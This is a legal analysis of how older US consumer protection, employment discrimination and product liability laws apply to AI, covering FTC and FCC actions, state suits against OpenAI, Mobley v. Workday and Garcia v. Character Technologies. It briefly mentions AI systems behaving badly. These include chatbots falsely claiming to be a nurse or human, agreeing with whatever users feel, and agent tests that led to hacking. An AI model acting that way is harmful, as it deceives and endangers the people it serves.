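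The reversal does show how fragile enforcement under a general law can be. In December 2025, a new majority at the commission freed Rytr from an order that was supposed to last 20 years, even though the wording of Section 5 had not changed in the past year.

### The proposed policy statement of 2026

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when state law leads AI developers to alter their models' outputs. The agency responded on July 1, 2026, with a proposed policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy. It voted 2 to 0 to seek public comment (FTC, 2026).

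Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the theory. The FTC starts from a test for deception that it published in 1983:

- A company makes a representation, leaves something out or follows a practice that is likely to mislead.
- The consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The matter is *material*, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does about the product.

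AI companies tell customers that their systems are designed to answer as accurately and faithfully as possible. The agency reasons that if a developer quietly steers the answers toward some other goal, customers are likely to be misled about what they are paying for. The developer can avoid this by disclosing the steering, but a line buried in the terms of service is not enough.

The FTC's main target is Colorado. The agency says companies will be tempted to adjust accurate answers if a state law makes them liable for discriminatory outcomes, and that a company that does so without telling anyone can't use the state law as a defense. It also says federal law implicitly preempts such a law wherever the two conflict.

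The FTC takes nearly the opposite position from the vitamin company, which says that a new AI law shows that an old consumer law did not cover AI. In the FTC's view, an old consumer law covers AI so fully that it overrides part of a new AI law. The positions are not strict opposites, because federal law can displace state law in a way that one state statute can't displace another. Still, an administration hostile to AI regulation chose to rely on the general statute, and denying that the statute covers AI would have undercut its own policy.

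The FTC has been much less consistent about what the FTC Act requires of AI companies than about whether the act covers AI. In the 2023 joint statement, the FTC under Lina Khan warned that using automated tools with discriminatory effects may violate the act. Under the agency's 2026 proposal, a developer that adjusts its model to avoid such effects without disclosing it may also violate the act. A judge who gives weight to an agency's consistency would therefore have much more reason to respect the FTC's view that AI is covered than to follow either of its views on what companies must do about bias.

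The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) has also drawn criticism on substance. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the agency of falsely treating any attempt to remove bias as a loss of accuracy, and asks it to drop the plan. *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026), from the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, points out that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. The real one was an ordinary case about a company that exaggerated what its conversational AI could do. The firm also notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can give. This one is even less binding while it remains a proposal, and the official notice gives no effective date.

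The FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from *hallucinations*, the false statements that a model produces because of its technical limits. It does not think that hallucinations "in and of themselves" raise a problem under Section 5, although a company could still deceive people by misstating how often they occur. This distinction could matter more to the vitamin company than anything about Colorado. The company would argue that nobody told the bot to be a nurse, so the claim was a malfunction and not a deceptive practice.

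That defense is better than the negative implication because it doesn't depend on the Chatbot Act, and many state consumer statutes direct judges to consider the FTC's interpretations of Section 5. The attorney general could answer that the federal test is whether a statement was likely to mislead, and that intent is not an element. She could also answer that a company has made a choice if it learns its bot poses as a nurse and leaves it running. But both sides would accept that the 1974 ban applies to chatbots, and they would be arguing about what it requires.

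### The FCC and the word "artificial"

In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, both applied an old law to AI and proposed new rules for AI. The old law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed to receive them. In January, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. On February 8, the FCC announced a unanimous ruling that "artificial" voices include AI-generated ones.

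The commission did not claim to add anything to the statute. In 1991 Congress had in mind the machines that telemarketers then used, but it chose the word "artificial", which describes the voice, and a cloned voice is artificial on any ordinary reading. "Artificial" and "prerecorded" are separate words in the statute, joined by "or", and only the second describes a recording. This weakens an argument a caller could make, that a modern voice agent resembles a live person more than a recording because it listens and answers.

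Six months later the FCC proposed rules specifically for AI calls. Its proposed definition of an "AI-generated call" would include text messages. Callers would have to mention AI when asking for consent, and disclose at the start of each AI-generated call that AI was producing it. A telemarketer sued over a cloned voice could argue that the commission would not have needed a definition if the 1991 act already covered AI.

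The rest of the proposal makes that argument hard to sustain. The FCC also proposed to exempt calls by people with speech or hearing disabilities who use AI to speak for them. Those callers need an exemption only if the 1991 act already restricts AI voices. The other proposals would add new duties. The act requires consent to an artificial voice, but it doesn't require callers to say what kind of artificial voice they are using. Because the FCC openly applied the act to AI voices before proposing to add to it, there is little reason to infer from the new rules that the act didn't already cover them.

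The FCC's ruling carries less force in court than when the agency issued it. Many federal trial judges then treated the commission's readings of the telephone act as binding. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a trial judge in a private suit must interpret the act independently, giving the agency's view appropriate respect but not treating it as binding. A defendant may now contest the FCC's reading, though a judge could reach the same result from the word "artificial" alone.

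### Warnings from state attorneys general

State attorneys general enforce most state consumer protection statutes, and several told businesses early on that those statutes cover AI. In April 2024, Massachusetts published an advisory on how its 1967 consumer protection act applies to AI. It listed overstating what an AI system can do and using chatbots or cloned voices to trick people into a transaction among the unlawful practices. Oregon issued similar guidance in December 2024.

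In January 2025, California's attorney general issued an advisory explaining how the state's long-standing ban on unfair competition applies to AI. The advisory also describes the AI statutes that the legislature had recently passed. Readers would be unlikely to conclude from the new statutes that the older law did not apply to AI.

These advisories can help a regulator in court, though they are not binding. If Massachusetts later added "including by means of AI" to its 1967 act, the attorney general could cite the 2024 advisory as an earlier interpretation to support the argument that the new words only clarify the act. An advisory also weakens a fair notice defense like the one in *Wyndham*. If a state had warned about chatbots in 2024, a vitamin seller there would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a suit.

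Texas had gone beyond warnings by September 2024, when it settled with Pieces Technologies. The company sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' records, and advertised it as having an extremely low rate of serious errors. The state relied on its general ban on deceptive trade practices, and two years later used the same law against a much larger company.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

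Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, on ten counts, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The first three counts in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) allege unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which dates from 1973.

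The wording of the act makes coverage fairly easy to argue. It applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines to include providing any good or service, or any other "thing of value", tangible or not. The state therefore doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT is a product, as it probably must for its separate strict liability count. Law360 reports that OpenAI denies ChatGPT is a product in private suits. To cover free users, Florida alleges that they pay with valuable data.

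Much of the complaint follows the DoNotPay case by comparing OpenAI's advertisements with the chatbot's record. The state quotes Altman promoting one model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and cites research in which AI assistants misrepresented the news in about 45% of answers. But Florida also alleges that the way ChatGPT talks is itself deceptive, because its first-person pronouns and emotional language falsely suggest that it has human characteristics. That theory is much closer to the false nurse example. If a Florida court accepts it, other attorneys general will have a ruling to cite when they treat a chatbot's own words as a deceptive practice by the company that runs it.

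The fourth count relies on a provision of Florida's act under which a business also violates the act when it breaks another law that prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The state uses it to bring in the federal children's privacy act of 1998, which was passed 25 years after Florida's act. A later law of this kind therefore expands what the attorney general can plead under the earlier one, whereas companies that argue from negative implication treat each later, narrower law as reducing the earlier law's scope. A new state ban on chatbots that pose as humans might well expand the Florida act in the same way.

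Most of the litigation so far has been about which court should hear the case. OpenAI had it moved to federal court, before Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). Florida called the company's reasons "frivolous" and pointed out that the state had expressly disclaimed any federal claim (Mealey's, 2026, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*). In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), without deciding whether the 1973 act covers ChatGPT.

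### Nine more states

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The second charge is that it collected children's data without proper consent. Texas sued on October 23. The fullest account of its petition is a blog post, Hetzscholdt (2026), *Texas's lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI's misleading safety claims*. ChatGPT wrote the post's text, so it deserves some caution.

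| Plaintiff | Main consumer law | Other law pleaded |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 1, 2026 | Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | Federal children's privacy act, through the state act; negligence and gross negligence; strict liability; public nuisance; fraudulent misrepresentation |
| Eight states, October 14, 2026 | Each state's own law on unfair and deceptive practices | State privacy law in some suits, including Montana's |
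| Texas, October 23, 2026 | Deceptive Trade Practices–Consumer Protection Act | SCOPE Act, a 2023 law on children's use of digital services |

The main consumer laws in all ten states date from the 1960s and 1970s. The Texas SCOPE Act, among the newest laws in the table, may fit ChatGPT worst. Hetzscholdt's post observes that most of the act applies to services where users have profiles and see what other users post. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't obviously match that description. In 1973 the Texas legislature banned deception in general terms, but it wrote the SCOPE Act around the features of social media, so the more detailed law fits new technology less well.

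Some of the claims also stretch the older laws. Iowa has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) that it would use the state's deceptive practices act to investigate tests that had led to hacking. A ban on deceiving consumers clearly covers false assurances about safety. It is less clear how it covers an experiment that went wrong and harmed someone who was never a customer, unless the company had told its customers that this could not happen.

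The remedies states are seeking raise a similar difficulty. Texas wants the court to forbid OpenAI to release new models in the state until a court-approved evaluator has passed their safeguards. Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that Florida asked in September for an order halting the development of OpenAI's models. Orders like these resemble a licensing system, which legislatures usually create by statute. In the tobacco case, the threat of a ban helped persuade the Court that the old law could not apply. The parallel is imperfect because the FDA would have had to ban cigarettes, while a state judge can find deception and still refuse to stop a company from building models. Even so, an attorney general who requests such broad orders gives the defendant a reason to argue that the legislature never intended the law to allow them.

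### What OpenAI has argued

OpenAI's reported defenses do not include an argument like the vitamin company's. OpenAI has not publicly argued, in Florida or elsewhere, that a newer AI statute shows that consumer law did not cover chatbots. It may still do so, since most of the state cases are only weeks old.

OpenAI came closest to this argument in a private suit in Hawaii, where a lawyer claimed that its products endangered residents. MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) reports that the company called the case a political question, meaning one that turns on policy choices a court is not entitled to make. OpenAI's argument relied on lawmakers not having decided the issue, while the vitamin company's relies on their having done so. A defendant could combine the two by saying that AI safety is a matter for legislatures and that the Chatbot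 Act proves they have now taken it up. But courts have decided for generations whether companies lied to their customers, so the political question defense fits a deception case poorly.

### How much the record can prove

The vitamin company would find little support in the federal record on AI for an argument modeled on the tobacco case. Commissioners of both parties have treated AI as covered by existing consumer law, and many of the states that have sued usually oppose regulation. To make that argument, the company would have to find a disclaimer of authority over AI in its own state.

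Officials have an interest in reading their own powers broadly, though, and courts know it. The FTC had claimed a power for decades before a unanimous court rejected that claim in *AMG*. The number of suits also overstates how many people have considered the question independently. Bernard and Hendrix point out that the eight October complaints share the same lawyers and large identical passages. The complaints are therefore closer to one legal opinion that eight attorneys general adopted than to eight separate ones. Complaints also contain only allegations, and DoNotPay and Pieces Technologies settled before any judge had to decide whether the old statutes covered what they did.

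Enforcers applied existing law to AI, despite worries that they would wait for new statutes, but they were slow to do so. ChatGPT had been on the market for three and a half years when Florida filed the first state suit against its maker. Interest in new laws does not seem to have stopped officials from using old ones. Ferguson told Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, that the FTC's study of companion chatbots would inform both lawmakers and the agency's own enforcement.

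Enforcement priorities may change faster than the scope of the statutes. Branch (2026) writes of "the remaking of an independent commission" in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*. An FTC that answers more directly to the president will probably change its priorities with each new president. If it stopped pursuing cases like that of the false nurse, a deceived customer would depend on her state's attorney general, or on a private suit if her state's law allows one.

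## US court rulings on AI under older discrimination and product liability law

Private lawsuits have so far produced more reasoned rulings on AI and older law than regulators' cases, many of which settled or are still at an early stage. In the private suits, judges have mostly considered whether the wording of the older law covers the defendant or its software. They ask who counts as an employer in discrimination cases and whether a chatbot counts as a product in injury cases.

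### How a software vendor became an employer's "agent"

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, alleging that its applicant-screening software had learned from biased data and turned away Black, older and disabled applicants. He did not sue any of the employers that used the software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at those companies and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing for the same company.

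Mobley relied mainly on Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act, which regulate "employers" and "employment agencies". Workday replied that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024, finding that he had not plausibly alleged that Workday was involved enough in procuring employees. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), she let him try again and add the theories that Workday was an "agent" of the employers or an "indirect employer".

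She ruled on the new version that July, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She again rejected the employment agency theory, because the statutes define an agency as someone who regularly procures (that is, finds) workers, and Mobley had found the job postings himself.

Lin accepted the agent theory. All three statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Lin held that a company becomes an agent when an employer gives it a traditional function of employers, such as deciding whom to reject. Mobley had alleged that Workday's software recommended some applicants and rejected others, rather than only applying fixed criteria from its customers. The emails in the middle of the night made it plausible that no human had been involved. Lin therefore did not need to consider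 whether Workday was also an indirect employer.

Workday argued that if employers' agents were liable, the statutes would not need to mention employment agencies separately. Lin found that Workday had raised this argument too late, and that it was wrong anyway because agents and agencies do different work. An agency finds candidates, while an employer's agent might do no more than screen them. Mobley's own complaint illustrated the difference, since Lin rejected his claim that Workday was an employment agency but let him proceed on the theory that it was an agent of employers.

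Lin also rejected any distinction between an automated agent and "a live human one". In a 1982 case, an appeals court had held a company that ran a pension plan liable as the employer's agent for using mortality tables that gave men higher payments. That court considered what job the employer had delegated, not whether a person or a machine did the calculations. On Workday's theory, Lin wrote, the same company could have escaped liability by selling the employer software that made the same calculations. Joshua Landau had warned of this kind of loophole a year earlier.

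At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly built its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so nobody would be liable unless the vendor was liable as an agent. Workday suggested that legislators should fill any gap, but Lin saw "no need to wait for a legislative fix", because Congress had already dealt with the problem by including the word "agent".

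Her ruling does not cover every company whose software an employer uses. If a manager sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet program is not the manager's agent, because the program takes no part in the decision. Lin also dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate, which left the disparate impact claims. She had to assume that his allegations were true, and her reading does not bind other judges.

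A vendor elsewhere could still challenge the agent theory by arguing that the employer does not control it. In ordinary agency law, an agent works subject to the direction of the person who appoints it, but an employer cannot inspect the rules inside a proprietary screening model, so the vendor might say that it is an independent contractor. Chang, in *Algorithm as Agent*, answers that the law requires only a right of control, even one the employer seldom uses. Employers can switch features off, reconfigure them, overrule individual results or cancel the contract. That answer is reasonable for a tool whose recommendations an employer can see and override, but less convincing when the employer never learns which applicants the software removed.

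### Workday's argument from failed bills

In January 2026 Workday made an argument similar to the vitamin company's, though not about an AI law. It said that the age discrimination statute allows disparate impact claims only by employees, not applicants.

The statute forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in a way that would deprive "any individual" of opportunities "or otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee". Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, had read the last phrase to exclude applicants. They also noted that a nearly identical provision on labor unions mentions applicants, and inferred that Congress deliberately left them out of the provision on employers. But in *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2017), a judge in Lin's district had emphasized "any individual" and held that applicants can sue.

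To persuade Lin to abandon *Rabin*, Workday pointed out that members of Congress had since introduced several bills to amend the age statute, and that none had passed. AARP (2026), which represents Americans over 50, replied in a brief supporting the applicants that nobody can say with confidence why Congress failed to act, and quoted the Supreme Court to that effect. The House sponsor of one set of amendments had said that the act always protected job seekers and that the two appeals courts had "created a legal loophole", so introducing the bill did not concede that the courts were right.

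Lin rejected Workday's argument on March 6, writing that the Supreme Court had turned down similar ones (HR Dive, 2026). Workday had also argued that *Rabin* was no longer valid after *Loper Bright*, the decision that ended judges' deference to agencies. Lin answered that *Rabin* had never depended on deference, and that the EEOC's long-held view that applicants can sue was still persuasive. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, describes the dispute as "speculation about what Congress was doing versus decades of legal analysis".

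If one of the bills had passed, Workday could have made a version of the vitamin company's argument about people who applied before the amendment, but it would have struggled to win with it. The disagreement between courts is the kind of ambiguity that, under *Levy*, suggests an amendment is clarifying, and the sponsor's statement would have supported the applicants.

Several states have passed laws on AI in hiring, some of them before Mobley sued, but Workday's argument about congressional intent did not rely on them. They would not have helped it much, because a law Colorado passed in 2024 is almost no evidence of what Congress meant by "agent" in 1964. To argue that a newer law implies an older one did not cover AI, a defendant ordinarily needs both laws to come from the same legislature. That condition is easier to meet in suits under state law, so the argument may be more likely to appear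 in chatbot cases brought under state consumer statutes, or in disputes over rent-setting software, than in *Mobley*.

### Coverage without a finding of discrimination

Workday has lost most of its arguments that the old statutes don't apply to it. In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's own discrimination statute, rejecting Workday's argument that its liability must depend on that of its customers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision to hold that a vendor is directly liable for its own part in hiring. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that she then refused to let the company appeal immediately on the age question, so the Ninth Circuit may not consider it for some time.

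The company now has better arguments, about evidence. In May 2025 Lin had provisionally let older applicants across the country proceed together on the age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to reject the wider classes that the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its main points:

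- For the great majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that Workday's AI features ever scored or ranked them.
- The disputed features came from two different companies, and each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- In the plaintiffs' declarations, applicants met with rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from the nearly 500 that had not.
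- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

These are one side's arguments, and the hearing is on March 9, 2027. If Lin accepts them, the age statute will still cover Workday, but each applicant will have to sue alone, and few would find that worth the cost over a job they might not have gotten anyway.

The plaintiffs have also had trouble getting evidence about the software. According to Law360, a judge ruled in June that attorney-client privilege protected data from Workday's own bias tests, so the company did not have to hand the data over. This is an example of what Brennen and colleagues mean when they call older statutes reactive. The laws that Mobley relies on forbid a discriminatory result, but they don't require a vendor to publish test results that would help an applicant prove one.

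### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Mobley's case also shows how much disparate impact liability matters. If the law forbade only intentional discrimination, it would still have applied to Workday, but Mobley would have lost in July 2024.

Since January 2025 the federal government has withdrawn much of its support for disparate impact claims. The EEOC first took down its online guidance on testing hiring software for unequal effects. On April 23 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts" and directs agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In December the Justice Department rescinded its disparate impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers federally funded programs.

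None of this repealed a statute. Title VII expressly provides for disparate impact claims, and a president can't remove that provision by executive order. Chang adds that Lin did not rely on the EEOC's guidance in the ruling on agents, so withdrawing the guidance did not weaken the ruling.

The retreat matters more for enforcement. The EEOC had supported Mobley with a brief in 2024, and applicants in later cases probably can't expect the same help. The loss is smaller than it may seem, though. Even before the order, the agency had never sued on its own to challenge an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Its 2022 case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup concerned software allegedly set to reject applicants above a fixed age, which would be intentional discrimination whether or not anyone called the software AI.

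The change to Title VI may do more damage. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue to enforce disparate impact rules under that title, so when the Justice Department dropped its own rules, the people they had protected could not enforce them in court. Under Title VII, a rejected applicant can still sue if she can find a lawyer and the statistics to prove her case.

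The protection older law gives also depends on where a person sues. An older applicant in Florida or Illinois who suspects that screening software disadvantages older people can't bring an age-based disparate impact claim in the local federal court, because the Eleventh and Seventh Circuits have ruled out such claims for all job applicants. Those rulings are not about AI and would also bar a claim about a paper questionnaire.

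### Why courts ask whether software is a product

People injured by a chatbot face a different problem under the older law, because the strict liability they want to use applies only to products.

Product liability's limit to goods comes from the doctrine's history, recounted in SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an essay that favors extending the doctrine to social media. Before the mid-twentieth century, a buyer could usually sue for breach of warranty only if she had bought directly from the manufacturer, and to prove negligence she had to find the careless step in a long production process. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective goods because they could best prevent the harm or insure against it. Courts did not extend this rule to services such as medical care, where a patient deals with her doctor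 in person and can more easily show what the doctor did wrong.

A chatbot is like a manufactured product in that its maker distributes the same software to millions of strangers, but it is intangible and no two users have the same conversation. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a leading summary of American law, defines products as tangible goods but also includes some intangible things if people buy and use them in a similar way.

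Product liability law may not cover the words a chatbot generates. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher strictly liable after readers of a mushroom encyclopedia picked and ate poisonous mushrooms, because the information in the book, unlike the physical book, was not a product. Defendants in AI cases can also invoke the First Amendment, and they may try Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Section 230 protects online services from many claims over what other people post, but it is doubtful that a chatbot's own answers count as someone else's content.

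Judges have disagreed about software for years, as rulings on social media show.

| Case | Software | How the judge classified it |
|---|---|---|
| *Jacobs v. Meta* (California, 2023) | Facebook | "More akin to a service than a product" |
| Federal social media litigation (2023) | Several platforms | Considered each feature separately and held that some could be products |
| *Neville v. Snap* (California) | Snapchat | Called the choice a "false dichotomy" and let the claims continue |
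| *K.G.M. v. Meta* (California) | Several platforms | Services |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (Florida federal court, 2025) | Character.AI chatbots | A product for claims about the app's design |

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She blamed his conversations with chatbots on the app, which lets users talk with invented characters. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service and that its output was speech that users have a right to receive.

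In May 2025 the court let most of the case against Character.AI continue. It treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in its design, not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed, so the common summary that "a chatbot is a product" is too broad. The court also held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but said it was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech, so the company could raise the issue again with more evidence. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes both holdings and notes that the court later refused to allow an immediate appeal.

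The line between design and expression will be hard to draw. Suppose a customer falls ill after following advice from a chatbot that falsely claimed to be a nurse. The sentence "I am a registered nurse" is expression, but the customer's lawyer would argue that the defect was the lack of a safeguard to stop the chatbot from claiming a license. Nearly every complaint about a chatbot's words can be recast as a complaint about its design in this way. If a judge always accepted that argument, the limit on product liability for expression would have little effect.

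The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court will resolve that question in *Garcia*. The case produced a trial judge's opinion, which other judges may follow or ignore, but no finding that the app was defective.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

A larger group of lawsuits could produce an appellate ruling. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) coordinated twelve California suits against OpenAI on February 3. Most involve users who died or suffered a mental health crisis. The lawyers who requested coordination say several design choices fostered dependence on ChatGPT, including a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, and a tendency to agree with whatever the user feels. OpenAI supported coordination, but two plaintiffs opposed it.

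The order grouped the suits under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" but did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. It paused the suits until a trial judge took over, and it barred further challenges to the pleadings in the meantime. In its filings in these cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review.

The plaintiffs' petition also says that ChatGPT has spread "despite the complete lack of regulatory or industry oversight or safeguards", which OpenAI could quote to argue that existing law doesn't cover its product. A lack of oversight means that no agency inspects a chatbot before its release, but the maker may still be liable to a user who gets hurt. In *Wyndham*, the Third Circuit similarly distinguished between the privacy policies that the FTC could not impose and the injuries that it could act on.

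### How the *K.G.M.* plaintiffs won in negligence

The plaintiffs in *K.G.M. v. Meta* alleged that features of Instagram, YouTube and other platforms had addicted them as minors and caused depression and self-harm. Before trial, the court dismissed their four product liability claims. It reasoned that social media platforms are not tangible and that everyone uses them differently, which makes it hard to determine what an ordinary consumer would expect of them. The court compared applying product law to the platforms to fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". The social media companies still lost at trial.

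The court thought negligence was "better suited to providing legal regulation of this new technology". Negligence concerns how a company behaved, so it doesn't matter whether the thing it made is a product. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms.

*K.G.M.* shows that a technology can fall outside one older doctrine and inside another, although the case was not about chatbots and a jury's verdict sets no precedent. OpenAI could persuade a judge that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product and still face a trial over whether it tested the model carefully enough. That case would be harder for the plaintiffs to prove because they would need evidence of what OpenAI knew and what a reasonable company would have done.

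The vitamin company's inference also works differently here because judges created product liability. If Congress passed the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would treat AI systems as products, OpenAI might argue that chatbots had not been products before. In most states, however, there would be no older statute for a court to interpret in light of the new act. A judge would have to decide whether the reasons for strict liability apply to chatbots, and a legislature's later vote is little evidence of that. The bill could still influence a cautious judge, who might prefer to let elected legislators decide whether to extend a judge-made rule.

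### Denying liability under a law that applies

AI companies can look inconsistent when their side of the policy debate says existing law is enough and their lawyers then dispute what it covers. That criticism would sometimes be fair. Legislators would have good reason to feel misled if a company told them that strict liability already protects chatbot users and then told a court that chatbots are not products.

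A company can accept that a law is relevant without conceding that it broke it, as Workday did at first. In its 2024 briefs, Workday did not dispute that an employer's agent can be liable for discrimination. It argued only that Mobley had not alleged enough facts to show that Workday was an agent. Workday first argued at the hearing that agents could not be liable at all, so Judge Lin held that it had waived the point. Its November 2026 filings again concern facts, such as whether the software scored particular people.

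OpenAI's claim that it provides a service is also an argument under existing law, because that law treats products and services differently. Someone who says existing law is enough may mean all of it, including the defenses and the requirement to prove carelessness. A legislator who hears this from a company should ask which law it means and whether it would accept in court that the law covers its software.

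## What new AI statutes say about the law already in force

Many recent AI laws contain at least a sentence on whether older law applies to AI. Legislatures have forbidden defendants to blame the AI, preserved rights under other laws, and added AI to general statutes. Some have created separate duties and left injured people to sue under existing law.

### Clauses against blaming the AI

In 2024 the Utah Legislature provided that the fact that generative AI "made the violative statement" or "undertook the violative act" is not a defense to violating any statute the state's consumer protection division enforces. The clause now appears, almost unchanged, in a separate chapter of the *Utah Code*.

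The clause's wording implies that the older statute already covers chatbots, because a company needs a defense only if there was a violation, and a chatbot's statement can be "violative" only if the statute forbids statements that chatbots make. The clause would therefore give little support to a Utah company that was sued over a 2023 conversation and argued that consumer law didn't cover chatbots at all. The company could still argue more narrowly that, before May 2024, it could escape liability under a law that did apply by showing that the AI had done the deceiving. StateScoop's headline *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* encourages that reading of the 2024 legislation, although the word "potential" weakens it.

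California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, is broader. In civil suits over harm, it bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill's legislative record is good evidence that legislators did not think this defense had ever worked. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports "no examples of defendants successfully utilizing such defenses". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) calls it a "theoretical defense" that nobody seems to have used in the state and that would probably fail.

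Both committees discuss a well-known Canadian case. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterward. The airline then refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02. Without needing an AI statute, it held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether the information comes from "a static page or a chatbot".

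The bill's supporters wanted to avoid years of litigation over a point they considered obvious. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of its sponsors, told the Assembly committee that courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability rules as a corner store. In a letter to the governor that the University of San Diego (2025) published, the institute described the bill as "clarifying what even the opposition agrees should be the law".

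One passage in the record helps defendants. The Assembly committee thought AB 316 "could be impactful" where an AI tool acts in a way that its owner did not want and that no human design choice explains. Negligence depends on foreseeable harm, and a company may say it could not have foreseen what its AI did. In a suit over conduct in 2025, it could quote the committee to argue that the bill took away a real defense.

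The enacted text makes that harder to argue. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill might exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The statute, published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly lets defendants present evidence on all three. A company can still try to prove that nobody could have foreseen the harm, but it can no longer argue that the AI's autonomy is an excuse in itself, an argument that probably would have failed before 2026 too.

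Utah's narrower clause creates a different risk because it covers only generative AI and only the statutes that one state agency enforces. A lender that used a credit-scoring model, which generates no text, might argue that the legislature deliberately left the excuse available to companies like it. The Supreme Court drew a similar inference in *Gross*. The borrower's best answer is that the excuse never existed, so the legislature could not have preserved it by omitting credit scoring. California avoided most of this problem by covering all AI and civil actions generally.

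### Clauses that preserve other laws

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk, has a savings clause in Article 2(9). The clause makes the act "without prejudice to" EU rules on consumer protection and product safety, so those rules still apply in full. A company whose chatbot deceives customers in France can't argue that the AI Act has replaced European consumer law.

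Article 2(9) of the EU AI Act expressly preserves existing rules in only two fields, but Recital 9 in the preamble has a longer list that includes data protection, fundamental rights, employment and compensation for damage. The longer list matters because a company accused of discrimination might argue from Article 2(9) alone that the act displaced the rules in other fields. Recitals do not bind anyone by themselves, but EU courts use them to interpret a regulation.

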